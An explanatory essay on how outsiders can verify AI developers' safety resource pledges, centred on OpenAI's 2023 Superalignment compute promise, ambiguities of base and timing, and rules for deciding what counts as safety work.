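# Checking whether AI developers keep their pledges of resources for safety

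## What developers promise and why it is hard to check

A resource pledge is an AI developer's public promise to give a stated amount or share of its compute, staff or money to safety work, which is work meant to make AI systems less dangerous. Compute is the processing that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. Developers have made such pledges since at least 2023, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has kept its pledge.

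OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the best-known pledge in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing inside sources, that the team never got near that share.

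Other promises take different forms. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, part of it from philanthropic donors. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to adopt protocols for testing their models for severe risks and reducing those risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes this commitment. The companies promised sufficient resources for the work but gave no figure. Anthropic offered time instead in November 2026, when its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

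The Seoul promise is almost impossible to break, because nobody has said how much is sufficient. The fund is probably the easiest to check, because the recipient can confirm that the money arrived. Most of the difficulty is in checking a pledged share of compute, because it never leaves the developer's control.

### Where the compute goes

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, covers five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI measures their capacity in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Its median estimates for December 2025 run from 615,000 for SpaceXAI to about 1.74 million for OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this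 hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies. DeepMind and Meta's lab use chips from fleets that their parent companies also use for other things, so working out which chips to count as theirs takes some estimating.

Developers use these chips for several purposes. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers regularly publish a breakdown like the one below. The shares come from their hypothetical example, and R and D stands for research and development.

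| Use of compute | What it covers | Share in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities R and D | Experiments on algorithms and data, producing training data, training more able models | 64% |
| Serving customers | Running finished models for users (inference) | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds back into training | Conversations that the company later trains on, directly or in paraphrase | 2% |
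| Safeguard classifiers | Monitors that check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R and D | Research with minimal effect on capabilities, including safety research | 4% |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime, new racks not yet in use | 7% |

The final training runs that produce released models are a small part of AI developers' R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final runs of its released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they found 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Safety researchers compete with everyone else for the chips used in this exploratory work, which is the part outsiders see least.

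The split of compute between R&D and customers also changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, but used more for R&D than for customers in 2024. A safety team with a constant share of the company's total compute over those two years would have had a rising share of its R&D compute. So a percentage means little unless we know what total it is a percentage of.

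### Compute, staff and money

Compute is the largest cost at these companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on R&D compute, $2.7 billion on inference, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. MiniMax's accounts list staff costs separately, at $48 million for the first nine months of 2025, compared with $142 million for R&D compute. If MiniMax promised safety "a tenth of our resources", that could mean $4.8 million of salaries or $14.2 million of R&D compute.

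Compute is easier for outsiders to check than money or staff. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Every job runs on particular chips for a particular time, so a company can log it in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour). Money is easier to add up but measures the work less well, because prices vary. Denain and Wu use a range of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour in their estimates, and at those prices $30 million buys between 10 and 20 million GPU-hours. Staff are easy to count, but it is hard to decide how much of their work counts as safety, since one engineer may spend the morning on a safety test and the afternoon on a product.

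A promise of one input can also be worth less than it looks if the other inputs don't increase too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that research needs both people to come up with ideas and chips to test them. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Nobody fitted those exponents to safety research, so using them here is only illustrative. But if they held, a safety team that got four times the chips and no new people would produce about 1.9 times as much. To produce four times as much, it would also need four times the people.

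### Safety work and capabilities work

Capabilities work makes AI systems more capable. One example is an experiment to find which mixture of training data produces a model that writes better code. An example of safety work, from OpenAI's 2023 plan, is deliberately training a model to have bad aims and then checking whether the researchers' detection methods catch it.

Much of developers' work serves both safety and capabilities. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it with reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts at tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this stage at Anthropic as the one that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be honest and harmless. There is no obvious way to tell which of the GPU-hours spent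 on this stage were for safety.

Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also helps safety. Similarly, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss real capabilities work. Both pairs want to limit capabilities research, and the rule makes sense for that purpose. But a developer that wants to show it has kept a safety pledge has a strong incentive to count the same work as safety.

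### Three obstacles

Companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute. Anthropic made a partial exception in September 2026 with the one-week estimate covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). For most developers, outsiders have to estimate even the total, and the error in that estimate alone can determine whether a pledge appears to have been kept. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind's total at the end of 2025 runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If a lab with the same range had promised a tenth of its compute to safety, and a reliable leak showed 150,000 H100-equivalents in use for it, that would be 15% of the low total but only 6% of the high one. An outsider who relied on the low total when the high one was correct would conclude that the lab had kept a pledge it had broken, and the reverse mistake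 would make a kept pledge look broken.

Even when every number is public and true, a pledge can be hard to check because the boundary of safety work is ambiguous. Suppose the company in the table had promised 20% of its compute to safety. Its non-capabilities research accounts for 4%, if all of it is safety research, and the classifiers that detect misuse add another 4%. Now suppose that 12 of the 64 percentage points under capabilities went to a training stage that teaches both coding and honesty. Counting that stage as safety brings the total to exactly 20%. The company could then say it kept its promise, while a critic who counts only the research could say it delivered a fifth of what it promised, and both would be using accurate compute figures. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) raises a similar concern about laws that apply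 only above certain levels of cost or compute, because ambiguity over how to count gives companies room to game the threshold.

Companies can also relabel people and budgets without changing what anyone does. Suppose a developer with ten safety researchers promises to bring its safety staff to 50. It could reach that number by moving 40 engineers who already work on spam and account security into a new "safety" division, without giving anyone a new task. Conversely, a company that breaks up a safety team of 25 and moves its members into product groups will look from outside as if it had dropped the work, even if they carry on with the same research. There was some of this ambiguity when OpenAI formed its Superalignment team and when it closed it. OpenAI said openly when it announced the team that members of its previous alignment team would join, so the size of the new team overstated how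 much had been added. When the company closed the team, Kahn reports, it reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained, and a staff list would not show how many of them kept doing safety research.

### Who does the checking

Staff are closest to the facts. At OpenAI, according to Kahn, teams received compute through a budget that the company reassessed every quarter, and could ask for more between rounds, so members of a team knew what they had asked for and what they got. They may not know the company's total, or what other teams spend on work that could count towards the same pledge. Speaking up was also expensive. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous for fear of losing their jobs or their vested shares, and departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back those shares if they criticised it. (OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never enforced the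 clause and was changing the paperwork.)

Journalists depend on such people and on documents that somebody shows them. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's spending in 2024 comes from reporters who saw documents prepared for investors that September. Those documents relied on projections for the last three months of the year. Epoch AI based its breakdown on that reporting and had to combine "training" and "research" compute because outsiders didn't know how OpenAI distinguished them. Other journalists estimate staff numbers. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people in the companies' safety-oriented roles might fit on one transatlantic flight. Such an estimate depends heavily on which job titles are included.

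Independent researchers work from evidence a company cannot easily hide, such as the electrical power of its data centres, satellite images of them and financial filings. They can make decent estimates of a company's total resources this way, but they learn almost nothing about how much goes to safety, because a chip draws power in much the same way whatever it is working on.

Companies have legal reasons to give investors correct figures. MiniMax and Z.ai published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong exchange in January 2026, and Denain and Wu call such documents their best source so far. Anthropic followed in October with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that begins a public sale of shares in the United States. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as showing roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. Sacra, an investment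 research firm, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2026 at $18.8 billion. Investors can't tell from totals like these how a company uses the chips it buys.

So far, regulators mostly see written descriptions of what developers do. Several American states require developers to publish descriptions of their safety practices, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes, but a company can describe a practice fully without saying what it spends on it. Dean and Larsen suggest including a compute breakdown in the safety framework that one of these laws, California's SB 53, already requires. They also suggest moving the breakdown as soon as possible into financial disclosures, where a false figure would carry real liability.

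Embedded assessors are outside evaluators whose access inside a company is comparable to that of its own staff, and they see more than any other outsiders. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take in evaluators from several organisations on those terms. Access to evidence does not include the right to publish it, though. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had high access to the company and could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could report that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them, but the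 public still has to trust METR on much of the rest.

No single group of checkers can see the promise, the total and the work all at once, so they have to combine their evidence, and the order of the steps matters. The checker first establishes how much was promised, of what total, and by when. The checker then defines what counts as safety work before anyone sees the figures, because afterwards each side will prefer the definition that suits it. Only after these steps is it worth measuring the amount from company records and cross-checking it against publications, staff lists, leaks and filings. If the amount is confirmed, the checker can ask how much of it the company would not have devoted without the pledge or a concern for safety. Developers still need to report all this in a standard form, and someone independent needs to audit the reports.

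## Turning a pledge into a number that can be tested

A pledge is testable if two checkers who have never spoken to each other would work out the same number from it, given the same company records. Few pledges are like that. Suppose a developer promises "a fifth of our resources for safety". A checker can't do much with that sentence without the answers to seven questions:

- What resource is it? "Resources" could mean chips, salaries or cash, and a company that falls short on one can report another.
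- What share of what base? The base is the total of which the company promises a share. If the company hasn't named one, it can pick the smallest total available, such as research compute without the chips that serve customers.
- On what date does the company measure the base? If capacity quadruples every year, a base measured six months later is twice as big.
- Over what period must the company deliver? Without an end date it is never late. With an end date but no milestones, it can put everything off until the last year.
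- Which team or purpose is it for? If the company names neither, it can fill the quota with work that other teams were doing already.
- Does the company promise to allocate the resource, or to use it? A team with a budget of 1,000 chips may run jobs on only 600 of them, because it has too few people or because a product launch takes priority.
- Who reports the result, and how often? If nobody has to, outsiders must wait for a leak.

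The base causes trouble even when a company is fairly open. In 2026 OpenAI announced a system for monitoring its most capable models, and put the cost at "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. If the monitored inference is a tenth of the total, the system costs 2% of the total, and if it is half, 10%. Someone who half-remembered the 2023 pledge could easily take this 20% for the old one. Anthropic's estimate for July 2026, which EconoTimes reported, at least came with a base and dates: safety work took about 6% of AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July. (A single week can't confirm a promise about a year, of course.)

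The choice of base can also greatly change how much money a pledge amounts to. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and about $2 billion on inference in 2024. A fifth of the R&D compute would have cost about $1 billion, and a fifth of both would have cost about $1.4 billion.

### What OpenAI promised in 2023

OpenAI stated its promise twice in the announcement of 5 July 2023, in slightly different words. It first wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend.

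OpenAI's pledge specifies the resource (compute), the share (20%), the date of the base (July 2023) and the end of the period (July 2027). But OpenAI didn't give the size of the base, and "secured" is ambiguous for a company that rents its chips. It could cover only the chips that were running that day, or also those that cloud companies had agreed to supply later. OpenAI also set no milestones and didn't promise to report anything.

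Journalists read the sentence differently. The Decoder took it to mean a fifth of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which seems to include future deliveries. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, shortened the promise further in a tweet, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported.

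One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. Staff could read the promise as "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years", and nobody told them which was right. It might even have meant 1% or 2% for three years and then most of the compute in the fourth. On that last reading, nobody could say that OpenAI had broken its promise until July 2027, three years after it disbanded the team.

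A year after the announcement, the purpose of the pledge was also in dispute. On 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". The senators left out the words "secured to date", which made the promise sound much bigger. They also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, which made it easier to keep. They asked OpenAI to give the actual percentage only if it did not intend to honour the commitment.

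OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied at the end of the month. He wrote that OpenAI had promised AI safety "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", and gave the timescale only as "a multi-year period". He added that OpenAI had always meant the pledge to cover safety work throughout the company, rather than a single team's, and that it continued to uphold the pledge. Because he had answered yes, the senators' follow-up question about the percentage no longer applied.

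Kwon's letter kept the word "secured", but descriptions of the pledge soon left it out again. NDTV summarised the letter as a promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to allocating "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts across the company, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

Kwon had a point about the team, because in the 2023 announcement OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute. His extension of the pledge from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general is much harder to defend. In the same announcement, OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation. The most natural reading is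 probably that the compute was for superintelligence alignment, whichever team did it. Under Kwon's version, OpenAI could also count compute used for, say, a filter that stops people using ChatGPT to write spam. His "multi-year period" also removed the four-year deadline.

### How far apart the readings are

A hypothetical company pledges "20%" in a year when it can do 100 units of computing, and its capacity triples every year. Over four years it does 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units, a total of 4,000.

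| What "20%" means | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of 4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fifth of each year's compute | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| A fifth of the first year's chips, running every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| A fifth of the first year's compute, spread evenly over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the first year's compute, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |

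Under the most generous reading of the pledge, safety gets 40 times as much compute as under the least generous. Most of the difference depends on whether the pledged fifth grows with the company's compute. If the company sets aside one chip in five in the first year and never adds more, safety's share of compute falls from 20% at the start to 0.7% in the fourth year. The rest depends on whether the company has promised chips, which keep working for all four years, or a fixed quantity of work, which runs out.

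Kahn's source used two phrases that leave this unclear. "5% a year for four years" is 20 units if the percentage is of the original base. "20% each year for four years" is 80 units if the base stays at its first-year level, but could be 800 if it doesn't.

If "secured" includes future deliveries, the answer lies in between. Suppose that when the company made its promise, it had contracts to expand from 100 units a year to 300 in the second year, and no further. It had therefore secured 100 + 300 + 300 + 300 = 1,000 units for the four years. A fifth of that is 200 units, or 5% of what it eventually used.

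Tripling is close to what has happened at OpenAI. Epoch AI's Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year. Spending isn't the same as capacity, though, because newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the electrical power of OpenAI's data centres, which the company disclosed, into H100-equivalents:

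| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | Estimated H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.7 million |

Power tripled each year, but computing capacity roughly quadrupled. If its capacity quadrupled each year, the company in the example would do 8,500 units of computing over the four years. A fifth of its first-year chips, running for all four years, would supply just under 1% of that total.

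These estimates also show roughly what the smaller readings of the pledge would mean for OpenAI. A fifth of its capacity at the end of 2023 was 20,000 H100-equivalents, which was 1.2% of its capacity at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had promised only one year's work from those 20,000 chips, spread over four years, its whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have done that work in under five days. The 20,000 figure may be too high, because OpenAI made the promise in July 2023 and was growing fast, or too low if "secured" covered contracts for later delivery.

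### Pledges of staff and money

Pledges of staff shrink in the same way, but more slowly, because companies add people more slowly than they add chips. According to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, headcount grows 2-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at DeepMind. A company of 1,000 people that promises a fifth of its staff to safety would have to assign 200. If it then doubled every year but kept the safety staff at 200, it would have 8,000 employees in the fourth year, and 2.5% of them would work on safety. At DeepMind's growth rate, it would have about 2,700 employees that year, with 7% working on safety.

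A company that counts its safety staff only on 31 December can move engineers onto the safety team in December and off it in January. It should instead pledge an average over the year, in full-time equivalents. It also needs to say whether the figure includes vacancies, since a team with 50 approved positions may have only 30 people doing the work.

A pledge of a fixed sum can shrink fastest of all relative to a developer's spending. By You's account, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If it had promised in 2023 to spend a fifth of that year's figure on safety every year (it made no such promise), the pledge would come to about $87 million a year, or 0.2% of its annual compute spending at the rate of that 2026 quarter.

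A money pledge also needs a rule for valuing gifts in kind. A developer that pays $1.50 for a GPU-hour and gives it to outside researchers at a stated value of $3.00 can report $10 million of support that cost it $5 million. Money should count toward the pledge only when the developer pays it out, since a developer can announce a four-year grant in full on the first day and cancel it in the second year.

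### A pledge without these gaps

A developer that wanted to make OpenAI's promise in its most generous form could write something like this:

> In each calendar year from 2027 to 2030, we will use at least 20% of our compute for research on aligning superintelligent AI. We have published a list of the work that counts, whichever team does it, and will not change it during those four years. Our compute means all the GPU-hours available on chips we own or rent, converted to H100-equivalents, whether we use them for research, for customers or not at all. It excludes chips on which cloud companies run our models for their own customers. We will count the hours that safety jobs ran, not the hours we budgeted for them. Extra hours in one year will not make up for a shortfall in another. Within 60 days of the end of each quarter, we will publish the safety hours and the total hours, and an outside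 auditor will check both against our job logs.

In the example above, this can only come to 800 units. The clause about cloud companies matters because Epoch AI thinks the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models could add around 25% to OpenAI's total. A company could reasonably include or exclude such chips, as long as it decides beforehand.

A developer that finds a growing share too expensive could promise a fixed amount instead, such as 20,000 H100-equivalents running full-time for four years. This is easier to check because nobody needs to know the company's total compute. But at a company that is growing quickly, it is a much smaller promise than a growing share, and calling it "20%" would be misleading.

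Companies have some decent reasons to avoid wording this tight. They can't foresee the cost. A fifth of Anthropic's compute spending at its 2026 rate would be about $8 billion a year, more than 18 times its entire compute bill in 2023. The research also may not need compute at an even rate. OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher first, and only then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work. Under that plan it makes sense to deliver most of the compute late, and a strict 20% in the first year might have left a small team with chips it couldn't use. But a company can allow for this by publishing a rising schedule with a figure for each year.

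Secrecy is another reason to keep a pledge vague, because rivals can learn something about a developer's plans from its total compute. This reason is weaker for OpenAI, which has since disclosed its data-centre capacity for three years running. Lawyers may also prefer a vague promise, since investors can more easily sue over a precise figure that turns out to be false.

The least admirable reason is that a company can be praised for pledging 800 units when it owes only 20. This can happen without anyone planning it, because people shorten the pledge to "20% of compute" and the company has little reason to correct them. OpenAI was also using its announcement to recruit researchers. Anyone who took a job there expecting a fifth of the company's compute to go to safety every year would have had trouble showing, from the text alone, that OpenAI had promised it.

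## Deciding what counts as safety work

A developer that promises compute to safety has to decide which jobs count. Much of its work makes models both safer and more useful, so it can make the share of compute it reports as safety several times larger by counting more of that work.

### The hard cases

Training on human preferences is probably the most important disputed item, because it can use a lot of compute. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. If they reward honesty and refusals to help with weapons, the model gets safer. They also reward clear explanations and working code, which makes a better product. A single comparison can do both: someone who prefers the answer without an invented citation is rewarding accuracy and honesty at once. Developers would have to do much of this training even if they didn't care about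 safety, since a chatbot that ignores instructions is hard to sell. (Whether a company would have done the work anyway is a separate question from whether it is safety work.)

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, for example by looking for internal patterns that appear when it lies. They may be able to expose aims that the model's answers don't reveal. But a researcher who understands how a model stores facts may also see how to train it on less data. Nobody can tell in advance which studies will lead to such improvements, so if projects are classified by their effects, a project's category could change years after it ended.

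Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities might ask a model to break into a simulated computer network. The result can lead a company to hold the model back or add safeguards, but the test doesn't make the model safer by itself. Evaluators often give a model better tools and instructions to find out the most it can do, and these improvements can end up in products. A training team can use the same test to check whether its latest model has become a better programmer. A checker could reasonably count hours spent on testing that informs a release decision as safety work, and the training team's hours as capabilities work.

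Misuse classifiers screen conversations for things like requests for help with cyberattacks. They serve a protective purpose, but a company runs them on its customers' conversations, so if its traffic doubles, the compute it can count as safety work roughly doubles too, without anyone learning anything new. The amount of compute also depends on how efficiently the company screens. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method at Anthropic in which the model that has just answered a customer also assesses whether the conversation was harmful. A separate classifier has to read the conversation from the start, but the model that answered has already processed it, so the assessment takes only a short instruction and a few words of output. With 1% false positives, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged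 as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

Anthropic uses this method of detecting misuse as an extra layer of defence. A company that replaced a separate classifier with it would report less safety compute, even if it caught just as much misuse. Zhang and colleagues also found that the assessments improve as the models do. On a loose enough definition, training a smarter model would count as safety work because the smarter model is better at spotting misuse.

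Monitoring AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer for someone, is a safeguard or a convenience depending on what you compare it with. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks the user's permission before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to what they are approving. They can also switch the requests off, which is unsafe in most situations. In auto mode, classifiers make the decisions instead. That is much safer than having no checks, but for a user who read every request carefully, the main benefit is fewer interruptions. Monitoring can take a lot of compute. According to OpenAI, its own monitoring system uses about 20% as much as the inference it monitors.

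Information security contributes to safety by keeping thieves from copying a model and removing its safeguards. American companies are far from being able to keep out foreign governments, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If those companies race to build superhuman AI, China could have the same systems right afterwards. But a company with no interest in safety would also guard its models, because they are its most valuable trade secret. Security takes many engineers and few chips, so whether it counts as safety work matters more for pledges of staff than for pledges of compute. If a developer has 1,000 employees, including 30 safety researchers and 70 security engineers, its share of staff on safety is 3% without security and 10% with it.

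Research on automating alignment work is hard to classify for a different reason. The automated alignment researcher that OpenAI planned in 2023 could probably also do capabilities research, since both kinds of research require programming, running experiments and judging what to try next. Training such a system is therefore hard to count as safety work, whatever the company intends to use it for. The hours the finished system spends on alignment problems are much easier to count as safety work. A developer that counted both could meet most of its pledge by training its next model.

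### Counting by purpose or by effect

The simplest approach is to count by stated purpose. Whoever starts a job labels it as safety or capabilities, and the company adds up the hours. This takes almost no effort, and researchers usually know why they are running an experiment. But the labels are easy to manipulate. A team that runs scaling experiments, which train small models to predict how larger ones will perform, can describe them, perhaps truthfully, as a study of how honesty changes with size. One of Dean and Larsen's main worries about their own proposal for published compute breakdowns is that capabilities compute will be misclassified, which they note can happen without explicit deception.

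Dean and Larsen go by effect instead, and any positive effect on capabilities is enough. Their central examples of capabilities compute are:

- experiments to improve algorithms and data
- generating or filtering data
- training more capable models
- running models inside the company in support of any of these

Read literally, the list includes filtering the training data to remove instructions for making nerve agents.

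"Any" is hard to apply because almost every safety project teaches a company something about its models. Dean and Larsen themselves depart from it when they define non-capabilities R&D as work with "minimal" side effects on capabilities, which includes projects that a strict reading of "any" would exclude. They admit that they can't give a precise definition, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large gains in capabilities with compute that it reports as harmless.

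We can't use the rule to measure safety work, though. When Dean and Larsen discuss moving compute to other uses, they treat safety research and non-capabilities R&D as the same thing, so any R&D that isn't capabilities work counts as safety. That could include a large study of how customers use a chatbot, which has nothing to do with making it less dangerous.

Westover and Sheffield avoid this by naming separate kinds of non-capabilities work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They want their definition to meet three requirements:

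1. Substantially restricting the compute for capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress.
2. This should remain true even if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label.
3. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even when they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

They point out that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity, meets all three. They prefer a narrower one because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and leaves room for outside access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. If the narrower definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest removing the exemption for narrow safety activities, narrow product development, or both. Without the safety exemption, a company's interpretability research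 would count as capabilities work. A regulator might accept that to get a workable limit, but nobody could use such a definition to check a safety pledge.

Westover and Sheffield would rather wrongly count harmless work as capabilities work than the reverse, which makes sense because the reverse mistake does more damage when companies can respond to the rules. If a regulator wrongly puts 40 GPU-hours of harmless interpretability research under a cap on capabilities work, the company can do 40 fewer GPU-hours of other work under the cap. But if the regulator wrongly exempts a type of training experiment, the company can move as many hours as it likes into that type, and the cap stops working.

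A safety pledge has the same loophole, because a company can fill its quota with any capabilities work that the checker wrongly accepts. But excluding too much safety work does more harm under a pledge than under a cap, because it can make a kept promise look broken. It also gives companies a reason to avoid safety research that might have practical uses, since they get no credit for it.

Westover and Sheffield also think it doesn't matter how their definition classifies activities that use very little compute. That works for a cap, since misclassifying 2% of a company's compute hardly changes the pace of AI progress, but not for a safety share that is itself small. If a company uses 6% of its compute for safety research, a disputed 2% of its compute is a third of the safety share.

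The side effects of safety work also matter when deciding whether to promise a fixed share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In its simulations, a regulator who commits to constant shares before knowing how well safety research works loses little compared with one who knows in advance, unless safety work also advances capabilities. The side effects then change how much is lost under a given division of compute, so it is worth finding out how large they are before fixing the shares.

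### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more about their research than regulators do and most of it will probably mix the two. It proposes that the government require developers either to use a minimum share of their compute for "transparent" safety research, where the company publishes the code and results, or to donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. An auditor would then mainly check that the company had published the work, and wouldn't have to decide whether each computing job was really about safety.

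Requiring companies to publish the work they count as safety research relies on their own interests. Suppose a company could use $10 million of compute to find a training method that would give it an advantage worth $30 million. If it can label the work as safety and keep the method secret, it comes out $20 million ahead. If it has to publish, its competitors can use the method too, so the company has spent $10 million and mostly lost the advantage. It would do better to use the compute for real safety research, or at least to keep its capabilities work out of the share it has to publish. Publication also lets outsiders spot flagrant violations.

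The incentive is stronger for some companies than for others. A company with far more chips than its competitors might profit most from a method that everyone knows, and a company that already gives its models away may not mind publishing. Publication also doesn't guarantee good work, since a company could meet its quota with huge, pointless experiments.

The objection the AI Futures Project takes most seriously is that companies would keep their most relevant code out of the published work. The most important safety research often studies the newest models, using the algorithms and code the company built them with. If publishing an experiment would reveal those to competitors, researchers may run it on an older or simpler model instead. Publishing the results would make the rule easier to enforce, but the results might not apply to the systems people are worried about.

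The AI Futures Project is unsure how best to handle this, and its current suggestion is to go gradually:

1. Start with a minimum of around 5% of compute, low enough to be tolerable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities.
2. Require companies to publish all results by default, and all code apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
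3. Let safety researchers ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the full records and would make sure that the company published any progress on capabilities.
4. Adjust the rules until they seem to produce safety progress without too much capabilities progress, then raise the minimum to around 25%.

The third step does require some classification, because auditors have to recognise capabilities progress to make sure that a company publishes it. But they only have to classify the material that researchers ask to withhold, which is much less work than classifying every job.

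Requests to withhold material could be common, since some safety work would be risky to publish, such as a detailed account of how testers got a model to plan a biological attack, or the code of a misuse classifier that attackers would like to study. Safety research can also advance capabilities, even when everyone follows the rules. In modeling its proposal, the AI Futures Project allocates 70% of compute to customers, 25% to published safety research and 5% to capabilities research. It assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which doubles the effective amount of capabilities research.

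The group describes an alternative, which it considers competitive, in which companies would keep their safety research private. Outside auditors would check that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its frontier models. The regulator would adjust the minimum according to those gains. Researchers could then work on the newest models without making anything public, but the auditors would need the expertise to make the judgements that publication is meant to avoid.

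### One ledger under different rules

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 GPU-hours in a week and records them in six lines. The last line is jailbreak research, in which researchers look for prompts that get around a model's safeguards so that the company can block them. The table shows how many of those hours count as safety work under each of three rules.

| Work | GPU-hours | Everything except scaling experiments | Preference training also excluded | Interpretability and jailbreak research only |
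| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling experiments | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference training | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse classifiers | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Jailbreak research | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total counted as safety** | | **500** | **200** | **60** |
| **Safety share** | | **50%** | **20%** | **6%** |

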